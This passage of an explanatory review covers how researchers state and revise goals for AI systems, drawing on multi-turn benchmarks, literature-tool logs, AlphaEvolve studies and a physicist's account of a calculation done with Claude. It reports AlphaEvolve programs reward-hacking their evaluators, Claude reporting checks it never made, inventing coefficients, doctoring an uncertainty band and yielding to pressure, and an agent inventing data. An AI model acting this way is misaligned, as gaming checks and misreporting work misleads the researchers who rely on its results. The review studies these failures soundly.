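The problem has nearly disappeared on code for two of these models, and Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding agents may be the reason. On database queries, five of the eight models scored 42 or 43 per cent. Such similar scores are odd for very different models, and something in the pieces or the simulated user may be causing part of the loss. The single-message condition cannot rule this out because it used the original wording rather than a list of the pieces.

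Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the user discusses a requirement. In one example, a user who is buying four bags asks about buying two, then decides to stay with four. The correct answer does not change, but rejected proposals like this one lowered accuracy by a further 8.1 points on average. Accepted proposals lowered it by 5.6 points, and two clarifying messages that changed nothing lowered it by 4.4. About 60 per cent of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected content. A chemist who asks whether methanol would work and then decides against it might therefore still find methanol in the protocol.

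*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) goes further by testing models with users who reveal details, revise them and switch to a different goal, each twice in a conversation. In its test of repeated changes, the four models, including GPT-5.5, became steadily less accurate on arithmetic problems as the number of changes grew.

### Misread intent as a rival explanation

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the model keeps its ability to solve the task but misreads what the user wants. They see early guessing as a reasonable response to training that rewards helpful answers and penalises evasive ones. The model fills the gaps with what an average user would want, and may take the user's next fragment as approval of its guess when the user meant it as a correction.

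They split performance into two parts:

*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ<sub>*I*</sub> *P*(*R* | *I*) *P*(*I* | *C*).

Here *C* is the conversation so far, *I* is a possible intention and *R* is the response. The first term on the right is the chance of that response given the intention, and the second is the chance that the model infers that intention from the conversation. Suppose a model infers the intention correctly 60 per cent of the time, and solves 95 per cent of the tasks where it does. If a wrong inference never leads to a right answer, the model succeeds in 0.95 × 0.60 = 57 per cent of cases, even though it is no less skilled at the task itself.

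Liu and colleagues' remedy puts a second model, called a mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with successful single messages. Liu and colleagues used five examples per task for this comparison and left those examples out of the test.

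With the mediator, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's score rose from 60.8 to 81.9 per cent, compared with 94.7 per cent when it received the whole instruction at once. GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5 to 72.6 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 53.6 to 73.9 per cent. A system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5 per cent, so forgetting seems to explain little of the loss from giving requests piece by piece.

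These results fit the idea that models misread intent, but they fit the earlier account almost as well. Under one of its rules, the mediator must use only what the user said and ignore the assistant's replies. This removes the premature answers that Laban and colleagues say models rely on too much. In both accounts, models also keep most of their ability when a request comes in pieces.

Liu and colleagues' claim that larger models or better training alone cannot close the gap is less well supported. They argue that users leave out information, so no model can recover it from the conversation. In these experiments, however, all the pieces have usually arrived by the end, and the mediator succeeds by using them. Training has also worked. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a method that recovered 75 to 100 per cent of the loss, although the smallest model became worse at answering single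 messages. Chen and colleagues trained four models to answer a full conversation as they would answer a clean statement of the same task, and accuracy rose by 10.8 points on average. Liu and colleagues' argument holds better for real requests in which the user never supplies the missing detail.

### Mistakes that enter during scientific work

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks closer to research than arithmetic and database queries. The researchers turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into sequences of 3 to 13 turns in which later steps depend on earlier results. They ran each sequence in two conditions, one clean and one with a plausible mistake in the information the agent received. The 13 kinds of mistake included a missing condition, a misattributed citation, altered data, an unsuitable method and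 pressure from a supposed authority. They tested eight models from 2026, with three runs in each condition.

In the set used to test false premises, GPT-5.6 completed 96 per cent of the clean tasks and Claude Opus 5 completed 89 per cent, so a long exchange alone is not enough to make these models fail. Each turn in these tasks specifies a definite step, whereas each new piece in the experiment by Laban and colleagues can change the whole solution.

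Mistakes in how the problem was stated, such as changed units or missing conditions, lowered task accuracy by 9 points on average. Mistakes in the evidence lowered it by 22 points, pressure on the conclusion by 32, and mistakes in the reasoning by 51. Presenting a correlation as a cause, one kind of reasoning mistake, lowered accuracy by 88 points. Part of that drop may come from the strict scoring, since a task counted as a success only if a judging model and human assessors agreed that the answer was right and the whole process was valid.

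An agent can also look productive after it has gone wrong. Mistakes in the evidence reduced accuracy by 22 points but reduced the agents' progress through the steps by only about 1 point. When the mistake was a bad citation, 74 per cent of the failures appeared at least two turns later. Among errors that spread beyond the turn where they began, 83 per cent were still there at the end. A researcher who checks only whether each step has produced something would miss most of these errors.

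A model's skill on clean tasks did not predict how well it resisted mistakes. A false premise lowered GPT-5.6's score by 31 points and Claude Opus 5's by only 17, so Claude Opus 5 finished ahead despite doing worse on clean tasks. The damage from bad suggestions is perhaps the most important result for someone directing an agent in prose, because a researcher can easily propose the wrong method in passing. Lyu and colleagues found that one unsuitable suggestion lowered the agent's score by about 45 points, and three lowered it by 72.

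### What agents ask and what they assume

An agent that notices a gap or a contradiction in a request could ask about it. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,142 requests in fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations. Experts took complete tasks and either removed necessary information or inserted a contradiction. For example, a request for a simulation of flow past a cylinder omits the Reynolds number, which determines whether the flow is smooth or turbulent. An agent that guesses the number may simulate the wrong kind of flow and still produce a plausible picture.

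The models could ask one question per turn for up to 11 turns before writing a final specification. A simulated user answered from the complete version of the task. The instructions told the models to look for missing and conflicting information, so the test shows what they do when asked to check.

GPT-5.2 did best on missing information, producing a correct specification with every gap settled in conversation in 52.7 per cent of cases. The best score varied widely by field, with 72.1 per cent for partial differential equations and 29.8 per cent for fluid mechanics. Models were especially poor at resolving numerical settings and the choice of solver, which a specialist would want to decide. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on contradictions, at 82.7 per cent, against 56.0 per cent for GPT-5.2.

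Somasekharan and colleagues also counted the cases in which a model reached the right specification without mentioning the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 31.5 per cent of the contradictory requests about partial differential equations, and it never settled one by discussing it with the user. The specification is then correct, but the researcher does not learn that her request contradicted itself or that the model chose between two readings. She also gets no warning when the model silently makes the wrong choice.

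These scores are somewhat uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the conversations, including its own. On a sample of 80, its judgments of whether a case had been settled in conversation matched a human rater's only 71 per cent of the time.

Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks in *Position*, a paper on scientists and agents as teams. They gave an agent based on GPT-5-mini ten discovery tasks, each running from an idea to a written report. In one condition, the agent could not ask questions. In another, it had a tool called `ask_user` and a description of the kinds of feedback it could seek. In the last, it also had to call the tool before every action.

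| Condition | Questions over ten tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0 | 0.39 |
| Tool and encouragement | 1 | 0.36 |
| Question required before every action | 92 | 0.24 |

When the agent had the tool and was encouraged to ask questions, it asked one question across ten complete projects. When it lacked an important resource, it tended to make an assumption and continue, and Emami and colleagues also saw it invent data or results. When it was required to ask questions, it asked for a judgement of its work in 71 per cent of them, for guidance, such as a choice between options, in 25 per cent, and for a correction in 4 per cent.

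Every question received the same automatic message telling the agent to continue, so the agent spent effort on asking and learned nothing. The falling scores therefore do not show that questions are useless. The trial also used only ten tasks and one small model, too few to draw much from the difference between 0.39 and 0.36. It is better evidence of how rarely the agent asked questions.

*LHAW* (2026) is better designed to measure the value of answers. It removes details from long tasks and gives agents an `ask_user` tool with access to the original request, so a good question can recover what is missing. It then measures the improvement per question. Gulati and colleagues report that the models differed widely in when and how they asked.

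### What simulated users leave out

In nearly all these experiments, a program or a prepared script stood in for the person. This allows large, repeatable comparisons, but *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) notes that replacing real users with simulated ones can change an agent's measured success rate.

The simulated users differ from people in several ways. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found them too uniform and cooperative. They gave complete information early, lacked real uncertainty and quietly moved on after agent errors that a person would object to. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that they asked more questions than people and were more polite. Designers also choose some of this behaviour. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a follow-up on question answering, prompts the simulated user to be lazy,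 give minimal information and not be proactive.

Laban and colleagues think their experiment understates the problem, because real users may misunderstand terms, give up or never supply everything the task needs. The experiment could also overstate the problem. A chemist who saw the model assume the wrong solvent would probably say so at once, while the simulated user reveals the next piece of the request.

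The simulated users in the main experiment also know their goal from the first turn and never change it. Chen and colleagues and *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* do include changes, but the experimenters choose each change beforehand and know the correct answer for both the old goal and the new one. Real researchers sometimes change their goals because of what they find. The invented chemist dropped the 80 per cent target for this reason, so no experimenter could have written the correct answer to her request in advance.

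## How researchers phrase and revise their goals in practice

In a simulation, the experimenter decides what the user wants. Researchers who use a working system bring their own questions, so a record of what they typed and changed can show how they state their goals without a script. But there are no reference answers to check the results against, and an observer often cannot tell whether the researcher got what she wanted.

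### What people ask a literature tool

The largest open dataset of this kind, as far as its makers know, comes from Asta, a research assistant run by Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI). In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed 258,935 queries that users agreed to share between February and August 2025, and 432,059 records of user clicks.

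Asta offered two tools in that period. PaperFinder returns a ranked list of papers with a short note on why each is relevant. ScholarQA writes a report in sections, with citations that open the supporting passages. Haddad and colleagues compared both with Semantic Scholar, an ordinary academic search engine.

| Average per query | PaperFinder | ScholarQA | Semantic Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 17.04 | 36.96 | 5.35 |
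| Entities mentioned | 4.00 | 5.14 | 2.25 |
| Relations between them | 2.17 | 2.68 | 1.20 |
| Constraints | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

Some users pasted whole paragraphs from their drafts before asking anything, and these few very long queries raised the averages. Keyword queries such as "piracetam efficacy" were still the most common style on both Asta tools, but their share was much larger on Semantic Scholar, at 98 per cent.

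Haddad and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label 30,000 queries by type of request. The most common request was to explore a broad topic, as in "GLP-1 and diabetes". Other users asked how often to collect mosquitoes for dengue surveillance, wanted help interpreting their own experimental results, or asked for a full methods section for a journal. Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools* (2026) gives examples of habits that users brought from general chatbots. One user asked ScholarQA to fill in a form with more than 15 fields about the drug sacubitril. Another told it to act as an expert in computational geoscience, although the tool has no setting for such roles. Another user wanted a PhD proposal that would evade plagiarism detection, so the logs probably include students as well as established scientists.

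Fewer than half of all queries stated an explicit criterion for the papers the user wanted. The most common criterion concerned research methods and appeared in 42 per cent of Asta queries. Users asked for a certain type or quality of publication in 11 per cent and for a certain period in 5 per cent. These shares depend heavily on what the labelling model classifies as a criterion. Semantic Scholar queries averaged 0.15 constraints each, so at most 15 per cent of them can contain one, yet 29 per cent were labelled as having a methodological criterion.

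A query can be reasonable even if it states no criterion for choosing papers. A newcomer to the subject may not be able to add anything useful to "GLP-1 and diabetes", and the log does not record which papers she would have found unhelpful.

Haddad and colleagues also followed the same users from their first query to their eleventh and beyond. Broad exploration fell from 61 to 53 per cent of queries, methodological criteria rose from 42 to 47 per cent, and requests for a citation or for evidence rose from 6 to 10 per cent. These changes are modest, and keyword queries remained common among experienced users. Haddad and colleagues suggest functional fixedness, the habit of using a new tool the way one used an old one, as an explanation. Two or three words may also often be enough, since a short query takes little effort and a user who dislikes the result can try again half a minute later.

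About 19 per cent of ScholarQA users and 15 per cent of PaperFinder users submitted a near-duplicate of an earlier query, typically within 16 minutes. Most of these queries added something small, such as a format or a preferred language. Haddad and colleagues conclude that users often discover a requirement only after they see a result. However, the additions they describe mostly concern presentation, and the logs are poorly suited to finding deeper changes. ScholarQA did not accept follow-up messages at the time, and the analysis of PaperFinder covers only the first query in each conversation, so it misses corrections made in later messages.

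Satisfaction is also hard to judge from the logs. Users rated fewer than 2 per cent of reports, so Haddad and colleagues treat a click through to a paper as a sign of success. There is some support for this, because users who clicked were more likely to return. But on PaperFinder such clicks fell by 24 per cent between users' first and fourth queries. Haddad and colleagues explain that experienced users get what they need from the list itself, which would mean that a search can succeed without a click.

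On ScholarQA, queries that gave detailed context had 1.47 times the odds of leading to a click, after allowing for differences between users. This is consistent with Laban and colleagues' advice to put all the requirements into one message. The result may also partly reflect motivation, since people who describe their research situation in detail may be keener to read the papers.

### What a mathematician supplies to AlphaEvolve

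Users of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve must define in code what counts as a good answer before the system starts, whereas a literature query leaves that to the tool. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs. In each round, a model rewrites some of the better ones, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the highest scorers become the starting point for the next round. A run can last for days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

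In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues studied how mathematicians state goals for this system. The 11 participants were faculty members and senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe. Some rarely wrote code, and others were fluent in Python. Over three months they created more than 2,300 experiments on their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability. Bäuerle and colleagues interviewed them, read their messages in a shared discussion channel and logged how they configured each experiment.

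An AlphaEvolve experiment has three parts:

- The problem statement describes the goal in prose. It becomes part of the prompt that the model reads when it rewrites programs.
- The starting program is usually a naive solution, which gives the model something to change.
- The evaluator scores every candidate on measures that the user has chosen. AlphaEvolve cannot modify it.

The prose influences what the model tries, but the scores decide which programs survive. If the two disagree, the search follows the evaluator.

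Few participants would have wanted to write all this by hand. In the interface that Bäuerle and colleagues built, the user describes the problem in a chat box and an assistant drafts the three parts, usually with some code to visualize each result. The user can then edit the draft or ask for changes. The developers worked with in-house experts for nine months and put what those experts had learned about setting up problems into the assistant's prompt.

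She can then do a test run, which shows the scores and pictures the setup produces, before committing to a full run with thousands of model calls. A critique agent, a model prompted with a list of good design patterns and known ways to cheat an evaluator, also describes the setup in ordinary language and points out weaknesses. A mathematician who does not read Python can then get some idea of what the evaluator will reward, although the model's description of the code could be wrong.

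### The kissing problem, from a sentence to a search

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is six in the plane, as anyone can confirm with seven coins, and 12 in three dimensions. In most higher dimensions, mathematicians know only an upper and a lower bound, and they can raise the lower bound by finding an arrangement with more spheres.

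Bäuerle and colleagues give "please find a new lower-bound for kissing numbers in 24 dimensions" as an example of a request that does not suit AlphaEvolve. They do not mention that a better lower bound is also impossible, because mathematicians have known the exact kissing number in 24 dimensions, 196,560, since 1979. A researcher could not learn this from the evaluator's scores, which would stop rising, as they do in many runs.

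In a dimension where the question is open, the first step is to turn the sentence into a test. If every sphere has radius 1, the centre of each outer sphere is 2 away from the centre of the middle one, and two outer spheres do not overlap if their centres are at least 2 apart. An evaluator can take a list of points, check all the distances and return the number of points if every check succeeds. This test is an exact version of the mathematician's question.

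Having the model produce the points directly still does not work well. The in-house experts found that the system did better when they asked for a search with a time limit, which updated the points and the search method together. Georgiev and colleagues call this search mode and explain that it helps because calling a model is slow and expensive compared with checking an arrangement. In search mode, the model writes a program that looks for arrangements, and the evaluator runs it for perhaps 100 seconds and scores it by the best arrangement it finds. One call can then lead to millions of attempts. Each new program also starts from the best arrangement so far and has to improve it, so programs that make large changes can do well early on and those that make fine adjustments can do well later.

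The mathematician still wants as many spheres as possible, but the evaluator now scores a method of finding arrangements instead of an arrangement, and it includes a time limit unrelated to geometry. Knowledge about spheres would not lead her to this version. Bäuerle and colleagues see this as a case of the gulf of envisioning. Their in-house experts spent many months learning which formulations worked.

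Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that the evolved search programs are hard to understand. However, the final arrangement is an ordinary mathematical object that anyone can check.

Other goals need less translation. In a statement published by Google DeepMind (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says he values tools like AlphaEvolve because they can quickly test possible inequalities for counterexamples. An inequality almost comes with its own evaluator, since the tool can try to maximise the amount by which an example violates it.

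### Why the mathematicians rewrote their goals

One participant wanted to slice all the edges of a figure with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional counterparts of planes) as possible, but the run stalled. A member of the AlphaEvolve team thought the reward was too sparse, because the system easily reached the obvious answers but then got no signal about whether a new idea was closer to a better one. The participant asked about partial scores, and they agreed to allow missed edges but penalise them heavily.

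The size of the penalty matters. Suppose the evaluator assigns each candidate a cost, and the search tries to lower it:

cost = number of hyperplanes + *p* × number of missed edges.

The search minimizes a score equal to the number of hyperplanes plus a penalty *p* for each edge they miss, so six hyperplanes that slice every edge score 6. If *p* is 0.1, five that miss two edges score 5.2 and four that miss eight score 4.8, so lower scores lead the search toward increasingly invalid answers. If *p* is 1.5, five hyperplanes score 8 when they miss two edges, 6.5 when they miss one and 5 when they miss none. The valid set of six then remains the best until the search finds a valid set of five, but the score still improves when a set of five goes from missing two edges to missing one.

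Even a good penalty may mislead. The participant pointed out that slicing 99 per cent of the edges can be a very different problem from slicing all of them. Georgiev and colleagues report a related limitation from tests on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve does best when a smooth score leads gradually to the answer, and it sometimes struggles without one.

Participants also rewrote evaluators because of reward hacking, which Bäuerle and colleagues describe as a frequent failure. One of the mathematicians reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. Researchers are unlikely to think of ruling this out beforehand. Suppose the kissing evaluator counts points with Python's length function. A program could return 12 valid points in a list whose reported length is 1,000, and the evaluator would accept that count even though its own code is unchanged. Copying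 the points into a plain list before counting them would be safer.

Some participants added a second measure as a cross-check and asked for the best score among candidates with no violations. The critique agent also warned of tricks that the developers had seen before, but new hacks remained common during the runs. One participant recalled that when a run seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating". Bäuerle and colleagues call the agent effective, but they rely on users' impressions and say that the evidence for such tools is limited.

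Rounding or repeated small strokes of luck can also raise a score without any trick or progress. The participants therefore checked whether the improvements came in steps large enough to suggest a new idea.

Most participants expected to revise their requests. Some pasted in a detailed description of their problem, but many wrote a short one and waited to see how the assistant interpreted it. One deliberately spent little time thinking about the request because it seemed easier to see what the system guessed and then correct it. The calculations on clarifying questions support this choice when corrections take little effort, and in the test run they took very little. Participants rarely stopped after a single experiment. One mathematician working on a matrix problem began with many short runs and moved on to runs of several days as the setup improved.

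When judging results, the participants seldom read the programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines. They looked at the score curve, the constructions and the pictures. They could check the constructions even when the programs were barely legible. The system's model-written summaries were vague but helped them decide which programs to examine more closely. A good construction was not always enough. One participant could not tell whether a result was a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy, and another let a run continue, hoping for simpler solutions.

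These revisions were hard to track. Participants accumulated dozens of nearly identical experiments and had to open each one to remember what they had changed. One mathematician also complained that a request to update a single function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. Because the evaluator defines success, a user who misses such an edit has unknowingly changed her goal.

### Finding a goal and finding a way to state it

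Bäuerle and colleagues introduce the term "intentmaking" for discovering and refining one's own intent by using a system. The user proposes an experiment, looks at what happens and adjusts the specification. They pair intentmaking with sensemaking, an older term for working out what complex data mean, and observed users alternating between the two. They contrast intentmaking with work on coding agents, where in their view the user largely knows what she wants and has to communicate it. Later they soften the contrast and say that developers who use such agents also refine their goals as they go.

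The term covers both a researcher's discovery of what she wants and her discovery of how to make the system pursue something she already wanted. Most of the detailed cases are of the second kind. The mathematician wanted as few hyperplanes as possible both before and after the conversation, and the user who encountered the list with a false length learned about programs rather than mathematics. Bäuerle and colleagues partly recognise this difference when they separate experiments on the problem from experiments on the instrument, which they compare to calibrating laboratory equipment.

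There is less evidence that participants changed what they wanted, and it consists mainly of remarks about starting with a loose idea and cases where an unexpected construction made someone curious about the strategy behind it. The total of 2,300 experiments is not evidence of changed goals, because a new experiment may involve a new aim, a repaired evaluator or only a small adjustment. The two kinds of discovery also call for different help. A list of known loopholes can save a user from rewriting her evaluator, but it would not have helped the hypothetical chemist realise that she cared more about catalyst cost than about an 80 per cent yield.

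The participants had far more support than most researchers would have. Each had a 45-minute introductory session, with help in formulating a first question, and could then write to the system's designers and to mathematicians on the development team. A team member identified the sparse reward in the hyperplane problem. Someone working alone might have concluded that AlphaEvolve could not handle the problem and given up. Computing time was also not strictly limited, and a user who pays for each run may think longer before starting one.

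The study comes from the company that makes the system, and it followed only 11 people. Its logs and discussions are good evidence that even experts with a precise objective had to rewrite evaluators repeatedly. The evidence that the interface made them more productive is weaker. Several participants have published papers based on their findings, but no comparison group used another tool. Mathematics also suits this way of working unusually well, since a program can score a construction in seconds.

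### What scientists want to check for themselves

A scoring program cannot measure everything a scientist expects from delegated work. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, reports on interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. They came from a network Ai2 had built through earlier surveys. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), all 17 worked in the United States, and Ai2 described the study as exploratory. They discussed tools they already used and more autonomous agents they expected. The interviews record opinions and reported habits, so they cannot establish how carefully anyone checks an agent's work.

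Many of the scientists were happy to hand over laborious tasks, such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures, but were more cautious about accepting the results. Several said they checked a system's answers against the original publications because they worried about subtle errors in confident statements and about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.

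Ai2 concludes that checking the answer is not enough. Researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for and which files it opened, and a finished report may not contain this information. Readers can use citations to check a report's claims, but to find a contrary study that the agent ignored, they would have to look in the trace or repeat the search.

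Researchers may rarely state such expectations in their requests. The Asta analysis sorts explicit criteria into six types: research methods, publication quality, dates, bibliographic details, citation counts and the availability of data. All six describe the papers the user wants to find, and none covers how the tool should search, for example by looking for evidence against the user's hypothesis. The interviews and the logs come from different people, and Ai2's own analysts helped draw up the categories, so this comparison is only suggestive. It fits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's view of goals as incomplete contracts.

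Ai2 groups the scientists' concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. The scientists agreed less about which uses of AI were acceptable. EconoTimes reports that one biologist declined to use AI for research ideas, while an anthropologist saw a use for it in routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed comments from AI on their own manuscripts but had doubts about showing it other people's unpublished work. A political scientist feared that restrictions on what AI systems may discuss would obstruct research into political violence, while others wanted stronger protection for data about the people they study. If a request leaves such preferences unstated, an agent that makes the same assumption for everyone will therefore be wrong for some users.

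The right choice can also depend on what the researcher hopes to learn. An early-career biologist told Ai2 that they deliberately limited their AI use while learning skills to teach future students. An experienced scientist might simply save time by automating the same procedure. The two could type identical requests for an analysis, and the agent would have no way to detect that guidance would help one of them more than a finished result would.

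Ai2 wants scientists to help turn these concerns into tests for agents. One proposed test would check whether an agent reviewing the literature overlooks contradictory evidence, and another would check whether a coding agent opens files without permission.

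## First-hand reports of research directed by prompts

Usage logs and interviews rarely cover all the steps from a request to a finished result. Researchers who write up a whole project can report what they asked for, what went wrong and how they found out. Matthew Schwartz, a professor of theoretical physics at Harvard, gives such an account in *Vibe Physics* (2026). In the last two weeks of December 2025, he produced a paper in quantum field theory, the theory of how particles behave and interact, by sending text prompts to Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the account in March 2026.

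### A physics calculation done through prompts

When electrons and positrons collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles. The C-parameter is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the shape of the spray. It is 0 when all the particles fly out along one line and 1 when they spread evenly in every direction. Experimenters have measured its distribution very precisely, but physicists can predict it only approximately from the theory of the strong nuclear force, by starting with the simplest outcomes and adding corrections for further particles.

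The simplest relevant outcome produces three particles, which must share a plane, and the C-parameter of particles in a plane cannot exceed 0.75. A higher value requires a fourth particle moving out of the plane, so the simplest prediction stops abruptly at 0.75. Near that point, called the Sudakov shoulder, the usual corrections become unreliable because they contain a logarithm *L* that grows as the C-parameter approaches 0.75. As an illustration, suppose each correction is α*L*² times the one before, where α measures the strength of the force and equals 0.1. If *L* is 2, the factor is 0.4 and the corrections shrink. If *L* is 5, the factor is 2.5 and they grow, so stopping after any of them gives a poor answer. Schwartz wanted a prediction for the shoulder that used resummation, which calculates the combined effect of the largest terms at every order.

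He chose the problem because it resembled a project for a second-year graduate student. The methods were established, he could check every step, and he was confident he could do the calculation himself.

His rules allowed him to send only text prompts to Claude Code, the version of Claude that works with files and runs programs. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations by GPT or Gemini if he had also obtained them through text prompts.

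Schwartz first tried a short request for the complete paper. He named the problem and the required accuracy, and asked for a derivation of the central formula, a comparison with earlier results, numerical checks with a named program and a final plot with uncertainty bands. He gave the request to all the leading models, and all failed badly. The request left out the order of the steps and most of the tests that would expose a mistake along the way. But it described the paper's contents quite exactly, so the failure has little to do with the kind of gap that let the invented chemist's agent choose a toxic solvent.

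Schwartz then asked Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 for plans, had the models merge the best ideas and told Claude to break the result into detailed steps. The final plan had 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude saved the result of each task in its own text file and wrote a summary for each stage. Before starting a new task, it read its earlier summary, so it could look up results instead of keeping track of them over a long conversation. Schwartz found this arrangement enormously helpful.

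A first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours. By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, but Schwartz found errors throughout when he read it closely. The project eventually went through 110 drafts.

### What it took to find each mistake

Some of Claude's mistakes were easy to see, and correcting them took patience but little knowledge of physics. Claude said it was ready for the second stage after finishing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first, and it tried to merge two tasks into one. Its first attempt at a paper read like notes, and later drafts contained repetitions and sections that it had forgotten about.

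Claude also reported checks that it had not made. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas gave the right results at fixed order (without resummation), it wrote verification documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. Elsewhere it asserted, without deriving it, that low-energy radiation raises the C-parameter in direct proportion to the radiation's energy. When Schwartz told it to start from scratch, it found that the change depends on the square of the momentum out of the plane. A reader could catch the invented coefficients by comparing the documents with the paper, but the false assertion is harder to catch because someone has to notice that the derivation is missing and then do it.

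The uncertainty band was more deceptive. Physicists estimate the error of such a calculation by repeating it with different values for certain arbitrary scales and plotting the spread of answers as a band around the curve. If the spread is large, the neglected terms probably matter. Schwartz told Claude to include three kinds of variation. Claude dropped one because it judged it too large, then adjusted the curve because it judged it not smooth enough. This resembles reward hacking, although the only score was Schwartz's approval. The plot looked as a physicist would hope, and the correct version in the paper looks similar, so its appearance gave almost no warning.

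The worst mistake was in the central formula, on which all the later calculations depended. This formula splits the prediction into parts for the original high-energy collision, the narrow jets of particles and the low-energy radiation, which physicists calculate separately and then combine. Claude had copied the jet part from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz did not see the problem at first. It took him hours to verify what was wrong. In two short sentences, he told Claude that the jet part was wrong and that it had to derive a new one from first principles. Claude then fixed the formula and recalculated what followed from it.

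Schwartz's correction was two sentences long, but only someone who had found the error could have written it. A general request would not have been enough. After the first rounds of repairs, he had asked Claude to look for further mistakes, and it had found none. His two sentences contain no equations, but they identify which part of a long argument is wrong and what kind of repair it needs. The rule against pasting in his own calculations therefore limited the form of his help more than its substance.

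Claude also did not know which standard cross-checks to apply, such as confirming that the result does not depend on an arbitrary scale or that it agrees with simpler calculations in the limits where those are valid. Once Schwartz named a check, even briefly, Claude carried it out in about five minutes, and each check revealed mistakes in the equations or the code. Schwartz estimates that a student who did not know how to do the checks might need two weeks for each.

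Clarifying questions would not have prevented these errors, because Claude gave no sign of doubting either its formula or the goal.

### Checks by other models and instructions about honesty

Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations, which he told Claude to write out in far more detail than the paper needed. The models caught each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral after Claude had set it up wrongly. Agreement among all three was a good sign that a calculation was correct, but Schwartz found a few places where all three had missed the same terms. For instance, none of them correctly applied a standard convention for subtracting the infinite parts of a calculation along with certain constants, which left a stray log(4π).

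This limits how many more errors a second or third model can catch. If each of three models misses a certain kind of error 20 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, all three miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of cases. If they always fail together, perhaps because they learned from similar texts, the figure stays at 20 per cent. Schwartz's account contains too few cases to estimate where the true rate falls between these figures.

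He also put rules about honesty in a file of standing instructions for Claude. Claude was not to skip steps with phrases such as "this becomes" or "for consistency". It had to show the calculation or admit that it did not know. Schwartz judges that such instructions helped a little, but not enough. Repeatedly asking Claude to check again also helped, because it tended to stop after finding one error.

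Repeated questioning is also risky, because when Schwartz pressed Claude to think hard about something, it would eventually give him the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it had grounds for it. The confessions he quotes, such as "You're right, I was just masking the problem," are therefore weaker evidence, since a model that agrees under pressure may also agree that it cheated. The altered plot and the invented coefficients are better evidence because Schwartz could compare them with what he had asked for. Researchers have separately tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached an answer.

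Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year student. It took two weeks, so by the first estimate he worked about six to eleven times faster, which fits his own estimate of a tenfold gain. He did not also do the calculation without AI, and the comparison depends on his expertise, since someone who could not find the error in the central formula would have finished sooner but with an incorrect paper. He reports that other physicists are using the result and that a follow-up project will compare it with experimental data. That should test the result without relying on the models or his own checking.

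### Ten weeks of experiments with a log of human interventions

Schwartz had no score for checking whether a draft was right. In machine learning, a program can often compute one, which changes the researcher's job. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) of University College Dublin describe a project in which one agent designed an image-recognition network over about ten weeks. They kept a table of human interventions.

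The network was a vision transformer, which usually relies on a mechanism called attention to let each patch of an image draw on information from the other patches. Safdar and Saadeldin instead allowed attention only between channels, the network's internal maps of different features. Few published recipes apply to this design, so the agent could not simply copy one.

People wrote a brief with the question, the constraints and the computing budget. The agent then proposed one change at a time, recorded its reasons, edited the settings or the code and submitted a training run. It kept the changes that improved accuracy and reversed the rest. It tested about a hundred changes, using roughly 2,400 hours of processor time.

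On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, accuracy rose from 69.67 to 96.59 per cent. The first change supplied 21.41 of those 26.92 percentage points. Progress later slowed, and in one stretch of 29 experiments only six improved accuracy, by an average of 0.17 points. The agent kept proposing plausible adjustments without detecting that it had exhausted this kind of change.

The researchers then gave it access to the scientific literature, allowed it to change the code and required it to cite a source for each idea or state that it had none. The share of its experiments that changed the code rose from 5 to 76 per cent, but the share that succeeded rose only from 36 to 38 per cent. The average gain per success, excluding the very first change, fell from 0.29 to 0.19 points. Safdar and Saadeldin think the run would almost certainly have stalled without this intervention,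 but acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the literature from that of the new instructions.

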